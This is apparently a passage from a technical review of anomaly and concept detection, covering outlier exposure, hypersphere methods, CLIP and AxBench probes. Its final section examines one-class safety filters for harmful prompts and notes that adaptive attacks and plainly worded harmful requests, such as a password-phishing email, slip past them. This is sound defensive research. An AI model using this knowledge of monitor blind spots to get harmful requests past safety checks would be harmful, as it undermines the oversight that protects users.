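| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.893 | 0.978 | 35% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 0.731 | 0.879 | 63% | 39% |
| Tiny ImageNet (photographs) | 0.649 | 0.922 | 66% | 14% |
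| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 0.827 | 0.977 | 42% | 5% |
| Film reviews (text) | 0.616 | 0.893 | 75% | 27% |

The outliers used in training didn't have to resemble the anomalies in the test. For example, a classifier of house numbers became better at detecting emojis as anomalies after training with ordinary photographs as outliers.

The training outliers had to be realistic and varied. When they were pictures distorted with noise, the network learned to recognise the noise and got no better at detecting anything else. Outliers from an image generator raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 0.881 to 0.896, whereas real pictures gave 0.972. The average precision of a CIFAR-10 detector was 78.5% with outliers from ten classes of CIFAR-100 and 85.1% with 30 classes, but adding more classes barely helped.

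Outlier exposure also improved a density model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. The model had assigned higher density to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs, for an AUROC of 0.158. Training it to assign lower density to outliers raised the AUROC to 0.758. The original failure is a practical example of the problem with ranking inputs by a density learned from positives alone.

### One-class objectives that use negatives

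A detector can learn from negatives and still keep a closed region around the positives. Deep SAD, a semi-supervised extension of Deep SVDD, trains a network to place normal examples near a fixed centre and known anomalies far from it. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, modified it into what they call hypersphere classification. If φ(x) is the network's output, the probability that x is normal is

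p(x) = e^(−‖φ(x)‖²)

which is 1 at the origin and falls towards 0 in every direction. Applying the usual logistic loss gives

- ‖φ(x)‖² for a normal example
- −ln(1 − e^(−‖φ(x)‖²)) for an outlier

A normal image has a loss of 4 at distance 2 from the origin and 0.01 at distance 0.1. An outlier has a loss of about 0.02 at distance 2 and 4.6 at distance 0.1. Outliers among the normal examples therefore influence training far more than those already far away, which have almost no effect. Without outliers, the loss is the same as Deep SVDD's with its centre at the origin.

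An ordinary classifier uses the same data and logistic loss but computes p(x) from a weighted sum of the network's outputs, so its normal region is a half-space in the space of those outputs. Comparing the two methods therefore tests whether a closed region still helps when negatives are available.

Görnitz, Kloft and colleagues (2014), in *Toward Supervised Anomaly Detection*, had earlier extended SVDD in a similar way. Their method, SSAD, finds a ball with centre c and radius R by minimising

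R² − κγ + η_u Σ ξᵢ + η_l Σ ξⱼ*

subject to

- ‖a − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ for unlabelled examples
- ‖a − c‖² ≤ R² − γ + ξⱼ* for examples labelled normal
- ‖a − c‖² ≥ R² + γ − ξⱼ* for labelled anomalies

All the slacks ξ are at least zero. The margin γ keeps labelled examples away from the boundary on both sides, κ sets the weight on a wide margin, and the two η parameters set the penalties for violations. The constraint on anomalies can create several local optima, but Görnitz and colleagues show that an equivalent problem avoids this when every example has length 1 in the kernel's space, as with the Gaussian kernel.

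### How many outliers does a classifier need?

Researchers usually expected a plain classifier to do badly here, because a sample of anomalies can't represent everything that isn't normal. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues tested this in *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) on six one-versus-rest benchmarks with large sets of outliers. The table compares their results with those of two methods that train only on normal pictures, Deep SVDD and CSI. CSI, which also learns from altered copies of the normal pictures, was then the best such method on ImageNet.

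| Benchmark | Deep SVDD | CSI | Hypersphere with outliers | Classifier with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.648 | 0.943 | 0.959 | 0.961 |
| ImageNet (30 classes) | 0.611 | 0.916 | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| CUB (bird species) | 0.590 | – | 0.832 | 0.841 |
| DTD (textures) | 0.568 | – | 0.727 | 0.733 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.863 | – | 0.873 | 0.864 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.976 | – | 0.982 | 0.984 |

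With plenty of outliers, the closed region made almost no difference. Training on the outliers helped a lot on the photographs but only a little on the digits and clothing, where Deep SVDD was already good.

The classifier needed surprisingly few outliers to perform well. In the earlier experiments by Ruff and colleagues, a classifier trained with 64 random pictures as outliers beat the best previous methods on ImageNet, including one that used tens of thousands. It needed about 256 to match CSI, a stronger method. The hypersphere method did better than the classifier only when outliers were very scarce. The classifier overtook it at eight outliers on CIFAR-10 and at about 32 on ImageNet and the bird images.

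Ruff and colleagues suggest that one photograph contains many informative examples because it has features at every scale, from fine texture to overall layout. To test this, they blurred the 64 outliers to remove fine detail. AUROC fell quickly even with slight blurring, and with heavy blurring the hypersphere method scored higher. But only the outliers were blurred, so AUROC could also have fallen because the network learned to separate sharp pictures from blurry ones, much as Hendrycks and colleagues' network learned to recognise noise.

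Random photographs were much less useful in other settings. On the simple pictures of digits and clothing, the classifier needed many outliers, while the hypersphere method did well with one. Both methods needed more outliers when the normal class combined all but one of a dataset's classes. In photographs of manufactured parts, the anomalies are small defects, which look little like random photographs. On this task, the hypersphere method reached an AUROC of about 0.70 and the classifier 0.66, compared with about 0.99 for a specialised method.

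### Training on a single outlier

Liznerski and colleagues also measured how much the choice of outlier matters when there is only one. For each class, they used an evolutionary algorithm to search for the image that gave the highest AUROC on the test set, and then for the one that gave the lowest.

When trained with the best single outlier, the hypersphere method averaged an AUROC of 0.793 on ten ImageNet classes, and the classifier averaged 0.755. The search used the test results to find these images, so nobody could pick them in advance. For the hypersphere method, training with the best image worked about as well as training with 32 random ones.

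The worst single outlier reduced the classifier's AUROC to 0.263, so it usually ranked anomalies as more normal than the normal pictures. The hypersphere method was less sensitive to the choice of outlier and outperformed the classifier with both the best and the worst outliers, but its AUROC on CIFAR-10 still ranged from 0.777 to 0.433. A misleading outlier does less damage to this method because it treats points outside a closed region as abnormal even without training on outliers.

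The worst outliers often had colours similar to those of the normal class. A hard negative can therefore be worse than an easy one when it is the only negative. If the only negative for "ship" is a picture with the same blue background as the ship images, the network has to rely on whatever else happens to differ between that picture and the ships.

### When narrow negatives make a detector worse

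Görnitz and colleagues built a small two-dimensional example to show how a classifier can fail. The training data contained two clusters of normal points and one cluster of anomalies, and the test data added two new clusters of anomalies. They measured detection at false alarm rates below 1%. SVDD, which doesn't use labels, scored about 40%. An ordinary SVM scored lower no matter how many labels it had, and SSAD scored highest. When the test contained only the kind of anomaly present in training, the SVM clearly beat SVDD.

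A neural network trained on too narrow a set of anomalies can also learn the wrong distinction. *Reimagining Anomalies* (Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues, 2024) used handwritten digits in seven colours, and counted red digits and the digit one in any colour as normal. A classifier trained with coloured letters as outliers reached an AUROC of 0.98, while one trained on real anomalies that were all blue reached 0.75. A generator then altered anomalies until the second classifier classified them as normal. The altered version of a blue digit looked roughly normal, but those of other colours did not, suggesting that the classifier had learned that blue is abnormal.

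The letters were better negatives than the blue digits, even though the test included blue digits and no letters. The letters came in all seven colours, so colour alone couldn't separate them from the normal digits.

A closed region doesn't prevent this kind of harm. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) compared methods trained only on normal data, such as Deep SVDD, with counterparts also trained on one class of anomalies, such as Deep SAD. It measured how many anomalies from each of the other classes the detectors caught at a fixed false alarm rate.

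The effect depended on how similar the labelled anomalies were to the normal class:

- With tops as the normal class and shirts as the known anomaly, Deep SAD caught many more pullovers, which resemble shirts. For dissimilar classes such as boots, it caught about as many as before or significantly fewer.
- With sneakers as the known anomaly, detection of sneakers, sandals, boots and bags rose to 80% or more, and detection of other classes barely changed.
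- With both shirts and sneakers, most classes improved, but Deep SAD caught fewer trousers than Deep SVDD did.

The largest drops in detection came from data on the misuse of radio frequencies. Training on one kind of misuse that resembled normal traffic raised detection of that kind and a closely related kind from almost zero to over 93%, but cut detection of two other kinds by more than half.

A variation on the earlier two-dimensional example suggests why training on anomalies that resemble the normal class can make a detector worse at rejecting other anomalies. The one-class dog detector in that example accepted 87% of wolves and 4% of llamas. Those rates stay the same if wolves differ from dogs only on the first coordinate and llamas only on the second, at the same distances as before. If the network then trains on wolves as negatives, it may shrink the second coordinate, because that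 coordinate doesn't help separate wolves from dogs. If the coordinate disappears, the detector accepts 83% of wolves instead of 87%, but 95% of llamas instead of 4%.

If the negatives had been far from the dogs, the detector would already have rejected them. Their loss would have been close to zero, so training on them would have changed the features very little.

The experiments with random photographs and those with narrow anomalies are therefore consistent. Random photographs differ from dogs in so many ways that a network can't reject them all by using one feature. If the negatives differ from dogs in only one way, the network learns only that difference, however many examples it sees. How varied the negatives need to be depends on the anomalies the network will have to detect, which is why training on photographs of everyday objects failed for manufacturing defects.

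### What a few labels are worth

Narrow negatives can still be very useful if future anomalies resemble them. Görnitz and colleagues tested SSAD on web traffic with 27 classes of attack, and used different classes for training and testing. All three one-class methods they compared detected the ordinary attacks about equally well. They then disguised the attacks with common web headers. SVDD's score fell to 70%, and a simpler extension of SVDD that learns only from labelled anomalies gained about five points. SSAD detected the disguised attacks almost perfectly once 15% of the training data had labels.

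Labelling 3% of the examples was enough when Görnitz and colleagues chose the most informative ones instead of random ones. They selected examples near the boundary that had few labelled normal neighbours. The test attacks belonged to new classes but used the same disguise as the known attacks, which probably made the known attacks unusually informative. The experiment didn't include an ordinary classifier, so it doesn't show whether the closed region was necessary.

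*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest comparison, covering 30 methods and 57 datasets. Ten of the datasets contain activations that pretrained networks produced from pictures or text, which are similar to the inputs of concept detectors. The methods include unsupervised methods, which use no labels, supervised classifiers, and semi-supervised methods such as Deep SAD, which are designed to learn from a few labelled anomalies and many unlabelled examples.

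| Share of training anomalies with labels | Median AUROC, semi-supervised | Median AUROC, supervised |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.756 | 0.608 |
| 5% | 0.810 | 0.727 |

With 1% of the anomalies labelled, most semi-supervised methods beat the best unsupervised method. Most supervised classifiers needed 10% labelled to do the same. With many labels, semi-supervised and supervised methods performed about equally well.

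These results show that labels help detect known kinds of anomalies. Han and colleagues split each dataset at random, so the training and test anomalies came from the same mixture. A test on only new kinds of anomalies could have ranked the methods differently.

They also generated artificial anomalies of four types. Labels helped most with clustered anomalies, which resemble one another. For the other three types, which include points scattered evenly over a wide region, the best unsupervised method beat most methods that used labels. This comparison somewhat favours the unsupervised methods, because the best one differs by type and a user would have to know which to choose.

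Labels also helped detectors ignore useless features. When the researchers added half as many random features as there were original ones, no supervised method lost more than about 5% of its AUROC, while some other methods lost up to 10%. These losses are a mild form of the dilution that affects distance-based detectors in high dimensions.

More recent work on time series also found that labels help. Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection*, trained a simple supervised network on the earlier part of each of five datasets and tested it on the later part. Its average score over several measures was 39% higher than the average for models trained only on normal data. Industrial systems often keep records of past failures, and a supervised detector does well if the same kinds of failure recur.

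### Features from large pretrained models

Most of the image experiments above trained networks from scratch. Negatives matter less when starting from a pretrained network, because it has already learned from pictures of many other things. Liznerski and colleagues cite PANDA, a method that adapts a network pretrained on ImageNet. It reached an AUROC of 0.962 on CIFAR-10 using only normal pictures, slightly above the classifier trained from scratch with outliers. Adding outliers raised PANDA's score to 0.989.

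They also tried CLIP, a model pretrained to match 400 million pictures with their captions. It needs no further training to work as a detector. For the normal class "dog", let s₁ be the cosine similarity between a picture and the text "a photo of a dog", and s₂ its similarity to "a photo of something". The anomaly score is

e^(100 s₂) / (e^(100 s₁) + e^(100 s₂))

If the similarities are 0.26 and 0.23, the score is 1/(1 + e³), or about 0.05, so the picture probably shows a dog. The detector uses no example pictures, but it is still contrastive in form because "something" acts as a general background.

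| Benchmark | CLIP without training | CLIP fine-tuned on normal pictures and outliers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.985 | 0.996 |
| ImageNet (30 classes) | 0.9988 | 0.9990 |
| CUB (bird species) | 0.971 | 0.975 |
| DTD (textures) | 0.902 | 0.946 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.590 | 0.960 |

Detection on ordinary photographs was already so good that training on outliers could add little, but this training made a much bigger difference on textures and digits. These tests may overstate how well pretrained models detect anomalies, because the models' training data can include classes that are meant to be unseen. Liznerski and colleagues note that when CLIP's developers removed overlapping pictures in a similar check, average accuracy fell only slightly.

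With models like CLIP, negatives can be words instead of pictures. A method called NegLabel searches a large dictionary for words unlike the known classes, then measures whether a picture matches the known labels better than these negative labels. Leaving out a step that averages over groups of words, its score is

S(x) = A / (A + N)

where A is the sum of e^h over the known labels, N is the same sum over the negative labels, and h is the scaled similarity between the picture and each label. A low score means that the picture probably belongs to none of the known classes.

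Some of the words it finds are not really negative. If "hound" ends up among the negatives for "dog", pictures of dogs get lower scores. Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, treat the dictionary as a background set in which a share τ of the words are hidden positives. The average of e^h over true negatives is then

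(average over the dictionary − τ × average over positive words) / (1 − τ)

Suppose τ is 0.1 and, for a picture of a dog, the average is 11 over positive words and 1 over true negatives. The average over the whole dictionary is then 2, twice the true-negative average, and the formula corrects it to (2 − 0.1 × 11)/0.9 = 1. Since nobody has a list of the positive words, the method creates variations on the known labels and uses those instead.

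Peng and colleagues report better detection than earlier methods, but the subtraction may not be the main reason. If the variations had the same average as the known labels, the subtraction would change the scores but not the order of the pictures, just as hidden positives in a background set don't change the ideal ranking. AUROC and FPR@95 depend only on that order, so any gain must come from how the variations differ from the labels, or from the choice of dictionary words, which also changed. The new method picks words from dense regions of the dictionary instead of those least similar to the known classes.

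Negative labels can also lower the scores of familiar pictures. In *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out that this happens when invented labels for unknown classes fall between the known classes. Their method instead uses only the known classes. A language model lists the visible parts of each class, such as the body and handle of a basket, and the detector checks whether a picture contains these parts.

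Checking many parts can give a reliable answer even if each part is weak evidence. Suppose each part is detected in 90% of pictures of the known class and 50% of pictures of other things, independently of the other parts. With a threshold that accepts 95% of the known class, Liu and colleagues' formula gives a false positive rate of about 27% with four parts and 1.3% with 16. Real parts are correlated, partly because they share a background, so the method masks and blurs the rest of the picture before checking each one. It also compares how the parts fit together, since a cup can have a body and a handle much like a basket's. On the bird benchmark, the full method reduced false positives by about 55%.

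## Comparisons on concepts in language models

Most of the anomaly-detection experiments trained a whole network to recognise one normal class, but concept detectors for language models usually have to work on a frozen network and cover hundreds of concepts. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this setting.

### AxBench

AxBench has four detection tasks, one for each of two layers in two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each task has 500 concepts, such as biographical information or debugging tools. For each concept, a method can train on 144 texts, half with the concept and half without, and is tested on about 72 more.

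Three kinds of text go into the data:

- GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote the positives by answering instructions while working in the concept.
- The Gemma model under study wrote the negatives by answering ordinary instructions. All 500 concepts share these negatives.
- GPT-4o-mini also wrote hard negatives, which appear only in the test. They use a word related to the concept in a different sense, as a text about a savings bank might for the concept "river banks".

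GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives but not the ordinary negatives, so a detector could score well in training by recognising GPT-4o-mini's style. Such a detector would score worse in the test, because GPT-4o-mini also wrote the hard negatives.

Wu and colleagues also tested detection of rare concepts by adding 3,600 negatives, which left about 1% positives. They scored this test with F1, the harmonic mean of the share of positives found and the share of detections that are correct. The table gives averages over the four tasks.

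| Method | AUROC | F1, half positives | F1, about 1% positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction for detection and steering) | 0.938 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Asking GPT-4o-mini | 0.929 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | – | – |
| Classifier using word counts | 0.914 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
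| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature matched by description | 0.695 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| First principal component of the positives | 0.652 | 0.74 | 0.11 |

The top three AUROCs don't differ significantly. When half the texts are positive, flagging every text gives an F1 of 0.67, so the bottom two methods did little better than that. When 1% were positive, difference-in-means scored an F1 of 0.71–0.79, depending on the task, and the principal component scored 0.04–0.16. An F1 of 0.75 could mean catching 27 of 36 positives with nine false alarms among roughly 3,600 negatives. Wu and colleagues picked each threshold to maximise F1, apparently on the test data, so a threshold set in advance would probably do worse.

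Difference-in-means may have performed well partly because the training negatives contained no hard cases, where a trained probe should have the largest advantage over an average.

### The positives-only methods

The principal component's score of 0.652 is poor evidence against one-class detection because, as with dog pictures, the direction in which the positives vary most need not represent the concept. Wu and colleagues did not test Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours or even the distance to the positives' mean.

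The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, and their description of the method includes no step for choosing it. If the correct sign gave an AUROC of 0.8 for every concept but a quarter of the directions had the wrong sign, the average AUROC would be 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65.

Wu and colleagues report that fitting the principal component to positives and negatives together made no significant difference. The appendix they cite contains only experiments on sparse autoencoders, so the figures for this comparison are missing. If the claim is right, the poor result is due more to the method than to the lack of negatives. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) instead uses "PCA" to mean the contrastive version, which is computed from differences between paired positives and negatives.

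The supervised steering vector is a more interesting positives-only result. It is a vector w, added to the activation at every token, that makes the positive texts as probable as possible for the language model:

minimise −Σ ln P(next token | previous tokens, activations + w)

The objective sums over only the tokens of the positive responses, so it uses no negatives. Used as a detector, w still reached an AUROC of 0.912. The model's own predictions probably serve as a kind of background. If the model already gives a common word high probability, changing w to favour that word barely improves the objective, so w mostly captures what is unusual about the positives. But the results were uneven. With 1% positives, F1 ranged from 0.69 on one layer of the smaller model to 0.22 on one layer of the larger.

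### Sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of detectors from unlabelled activations. It approximates each activation a as a weighted sum of learned directions:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

The weight fᵢ is the strength of feature i. It equals wᵢ·a + bᵢ when that number exceeds the feature's own threshold, and zero otherwise, so each feature is a linear detector. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for using many features at once.

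The SAE is trained only on a background set, with no labelled positives or negatives, so it is neither one-class nor contrastive in the usual sense. Labels come in afterwards, when someone has to work out which feature corresponds to "dog".

A language model can describe each feature from the texts that activate it. AxBench uses such descriptions as its concepts, and the features averaged only 0.695 at detecting the concepts in their own descriptions. This score partly depends on how good the descriptions are. Wu and colleagues note that the descriptions often focus on single words and miss broader ideas.

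The other way to choose a feature is to score the labelled training texts with every feature and keep the one with the highest AUROC. This raised the average to 0.917. The selection is contrastive even though the features aren't. Positives alone wouldn't be enough, because a feature active on almost all text is also active on every positive. A background set could replace the negatives by showing how often each feature is active on ordinary text.

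Selecting a feature is less prone to overfitting than fitting thousands of weights, but it works only if the SAE has a feature close to the concept.

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) found that a much simpler collection of detectors can do better. The method takes activations from general text, subtracts a shared centre and scales each to length 1. It then goes through them one at a time, adding each to the nearest existing region if it is close enough and otherwise starting a new region. Each region's detector scores a text by the highest cosine similarity between any of its token activations and the region's mean.

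On layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, choosing among 5,796 regions with AxBench's labels gave an AUROC of 0.937. SAE features chosen in the same way reached 0.911, and difference-in-means and the linear probe both reached 0.946. Building the regions took about a thousandth as many tokens as training the SAE.

These regions are very similar to mean-centred detectors built from positives alone, except that a clustering rule collected the positives. Their success suggests that many AxBench concepts form compact clusters of token activations. One-class detection depends on such clusters, but they may form mainly because so many of these concepts are about particular words. A concept like "deception" would be a harder test.

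### Detectors predicted from a description

Wu and colleagues also built detectors for concepts without any examples of them. They trained ReFT-r1 directions for about 16,000 concepts, then fine-tuned a language model to predict a concept's direction from its description, leaving out the 500 test concepts.

For the unseen concepts, the predicted directions had an AUROC of 0.945 on layer 20 of the smaller model, compared with 0.965 for directions trained on examples. On layer 20 of the larger model, the figures were 0.965 and 0.966. If this holds more generally, a one-sentence description could be enough to add a detector. However, the test concepts were probably not very new, because the full list contains many closely related concepts, including at least five about software error messages.

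In another experiment, they fitted a linear map plus a constant from one model's directions to the other's, again leaving out the test concepts. The mapped directions scored 0.954 on the smaller model and 0.974 on the larger. A similar map might help update a set of detectors after their network changes, without refitting every one.

### The positives' average against a trained separator

*SuperActivators* (Goldberg, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to combine token scores, provides the most direct comparison between positives-only and contrastive directions. It used images and texts with labels marking the parts that express each concept. Most tokens in those parts scored no higher than ordinary tokens. Only a small share, called SuperActivators, scored clearly higher.

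Their detector therefore sets a threshold high enough that only a share δ of the concept's tokens exceed it, and reports the concept if any token in the text does. The best δ was usually 2–10%. The detector can still detect many of the texts that contain the concept, even though it misses nearly all of the concept's tokens. If a text has 30 of these tokens and each has an independent 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%.

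With linear classifiers on a Llama model, this method gave an F1 of 0.87 for detecting sarcasm, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. For detecting emotions in Reddit comments, the F1 scores were 0.46 and 0.37. The alternatives included averaging over tokens and using the last token, but not the ordinary maximum that AxBench uses, so the gain may come mostly from taking a maximum. The researchers also used GPT-4o to surround the sarcastic or emotional sentences with neutral ones, which puts averaging at a disadvantage.

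Goldberg and colleagues ran every test with several kinds of direction, including the average of the positives and a linear classifier trained on positives and negatives. They first subtracted the training set's mean from all activations, so using the average of the positives is mean-centring. The table gives F1 for the text datasets, averaged over three language models. "Whole text" means they averaged each text's activations before building and applying the direction.

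| Dataset | Flagging everything | Positives' average, top tokens | Classifier, top tokens | Positives' average, whole text | Classifier, whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm (generated paragraphs) | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Sarcasm (expanded tweets) | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Emotions (Reddit comments) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

With the top tokens, the classifier did better in 16 of the 17 combinations of model and dataset, which included image datasets, and nearly tied in the other, on simple pictures of coloured shapes. Its average lead on text was 0.08. With whole texts the lead shrank to 0.03, perhaps because averaging removes much of the variation between tokens that a classifier would otherwise have to learn to ignore.

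Negative examples improved the direction, but often only slightly. This comparison does not fully test one-class detection, because the researchers used labelled negatives to choose the layer and threshold for both kinds of direction, and neither kind has a closed boundary.

### Directions from relations

Some concepts are answers to a question, such as "located in France" for cities. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, derived directions for these from the way a language model itself gets from the city to the country:

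1. Give the model prompts such as "Paris is located in the country of". Record the activation s at the end of "Paris" and the activation o for "France" at a later layer.
2. Approximate the computation between the two as o ≈ Ws + b. The matrix W comes from the model's derivatives, averaged over 20 prompts about various countries.
3. Work backwards from the answer. The direction for "located in France" is the average of W†(o − b) over the prompts about France, scaled to length 1.

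Here W† is an approximate inverse of W that keeps only its 192 strongest directions, out of 4,096 in Llama 2 7B. Keeping more made the results much worse.

The method needs cities outside France to estimate W, but it doesn't use them as negatives. When the researchers estimated W from a single prompt, accuracy was 69% if the prompt had a different answer from the concept and only 31% if it had the same one. They don't know why. W plays a role similar to the shared covariance in linear discriminant analysis. Once W is stored, a new country needs only a few prompts of its own.

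The directions were tested on relations including factual, grammatical and commonsense ones. In each test, the chosen answer was the one whose direction had the largest dot product with the activation.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Linear relational concept | 81% | 81% |
| Linear SVM | 73% | 75% |
| Average of the positives | 70% | 73% |

The SVM again beat the plain average by only two or three points. The relational method's lead over the SVM in accuracy was statistically significant on Llama but not on GPT-J.

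Every test item had one of the known answers, so the experiment doesn't show how any of these directions would perform on an unseen class. It also hides a weakness of raw averages, which include the offset that all activations share. This offset adds a similar amount to every country's score, so it has little effect on which country scores highest. It would matter much more for a detector that compares a single score with a threshold.

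### When positives are scarce

Datasets for monitoring rare misbehaviour usually have thousands of negative examples and only a handful of positives. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) studied this case with probes for spam and dishonesty. With one to ten positives, training on many negatives worked better on average than training on equal numbers of positives and negatives.

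If the two classes are equally spread out, adding unlimited negatives to a balanced set at most halves the variance of a difference-in-means direction. Five positives and thousands of negatives therefore give about the same precision as ten of each. A trained probe can gain more, because a larger set of negatives is also likely to include some hard ones.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write extra positive examples. At best, these helped about as much as doubling the number of real positives, and adding too many made the probes worse. One likely reason is that generated texts resemble one another, so a probe trained on too many of them starts to detect the generator's style. Probes on larger models needed fewer positives.

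Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1 on ten of the AxBench concepts with different amounts of data, from three positive and three negative examples up to 72 of each. Performance levelled off before 72, so such concepts may need fewer positives than that.

### Concept vectors against probes on human-labelled text

AxBench's texts come from language models, so results on text written and labelled by people are a useful check. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) used sentences from company reports and news. Experts had labelled 2,000 sentences each for environmental, social and governance issues.

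They compared linear probes with concept vectors from the Recursive Feature Machine, a method that trains a nonlinear predictor on labelled activations and extracts the directions that affect the prediction most. Both methods are contrastive. The table gives the best accuracy among four language models for the activation-based methods.

| Method | Environmental | Social | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
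| Linear probe | 95.1% | 92.2% | 86.3% |
| Recursive Feature Machine | 94.0% | 86.8% | 84.6% |
| Classifier using counts of words and word pairs | 88.3% | 86.5% | 85.6% |
| Language model fine-tuned for the topic | 95.7% | 93.4% | 89.7% |

The probe was more accurate than the concept vectors for every model and topic. It had more training data in the results shown here, but it was still more accurate when both methods used the same sentences. Its advantage may not come from better directions alone, since it learned how much weight to give each layer, while the concept-vector method averaged over layers.

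The probe beat the word-count classifier by less than a point on governance. Word counts also came within 0.03 of the best AUROC in AxBench. A high score on concepts like these doesn't require much understanding of the text, so it may be weak evidence of how well a method would detect something like deception, which has no characteristic vocabulary.

Hazenoot and colleagues placed each sentence inside a fixed statement that directs the language model's attention to the topic. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) tested this kind of prompting on content moderation, question answering and sentiment, and found that it made probes significantly more accurate. The prompt gives the network information about the concept before the detector reads any activations, so it could in principle also help a one-class detector by making the concept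 a larger part of what the positive examples share.

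## Detecting harmful or abnormal behaviour by modelling the normal

Detectors of harmful requests usually learn from examples of such requests, but attackers keep inventing new kinds. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a trained probe that blocked 89 of 100 plainly harmful prompts but none of the 300 prompts from an attack that adapted to the defences. One alternative is to use a one-class model for anomaly detection, fitting it to acceptable inputs and flagging everything that doesn't resemble them.

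### Unusual is not the same as harmful

The proposal rests on three assumptions:

- Acceptable inputs occupy a limited region, and a sample of them shows where it is.
- New acceptable inputs will fall inside that region.
- Harmful inputs will fall outside it.

A detector that flags unusual requests can flag harmless ones and miss harmful ones. If someone asks for a bread recipe in Swahili, written as commentary on a chess game, the detector would flag this harmless request because hardly anything in a sample of ordinary requests resembles it. It would pass a request for a short, polite email telling staff to confirm their passwords on a web page. That email could be used to steal passwords, but the request resembles thousands of harmless ones for short, polite emails.

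Both errors come from modelling only the safe distribution in the likelihood ratio. The bread recipe is rare among both safe and harmful requests. The email request is common among safe requests, but may be even more common among requests from fraudsters.

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, argue that adversarial prompts must depart from normal language to exploit a model's weaknesses. That is plausible for jailbreaks made of strange strings of characters, but much less so for harmful requests in plain words. If the model itself refuses the plain requests, the detector only has to catch the disguised ones, but it can do so only if the disguises are unusual too.

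### How Trust The Typical works

The method of Ganguly and colleagues needs no harmful examples for fitting. It works as follows:

1. Collect about 40,000 safe prompts from public sets of instructions and conversations.
2. Convert each prompt into a vector with three separate text encoders, and scale each vector to length 1. The encoders are neural networks, but they are not the language model that the detector protects.
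3. For each encoder, compute four measures of how a new prompt relates to the safe ones. This gives 12 numbers per prompt.
4. Fit a Gaussian mixture (a sum of several Gaussians) or a one-class SVM to the 12 numbers for safe prompts, and flag any new prompt whose numbers are unusual.

The four measures use a ball around each prompt. The ball's radius is the distance to the prompt's k-th nearest neighbour in the same set, either the safe prompts or the test prompts.

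| Measure | Definition for a test prompt |
|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if the prompt lies in any safe prompt's ball, otherwise 0 |
| Density | the number of safe prompts' balls that contain it, divided by k times the number of safe prompts |
| Recall | the share of safe prompts that lie in the test prompt's own ball |
| Coverage | 1 if at least one safe prompt lies in that ball, otherwise 0 |

Ganguly and colleagues tested the method on offensive posts and harmful requests. The table compares its AUROC on some of the benchmarks with that of two simpler one-class detectors and PolyGuard, a specialised safety classifier.

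| Benchmark | Trust The Typical, mixture | Trust The Typical, SVM | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbours | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| HarmBench | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
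| BeaverTails | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| XSTest | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

On OffensEval, the SVM version had an FPR@95 of 2.0%, compared with more than 50% for every trained classifier and commercial service tested. It did much worse on XSTest, whose harmful prompts are mostly short questions in everyday language, like the password email.

The simpler detectors often did worse than guessing. An AUROC of 0.23 means that harmful prompts usually looked more typical than safe ones, perhaps because a short, plain harmful question is closer to the average prompt than a long, unusual but harmless one. Most of the other methods in the comparison also did badly. Many came from image classification and needed substantial changes to work on text, which may have hurt their performance, but Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours needed no such changes.

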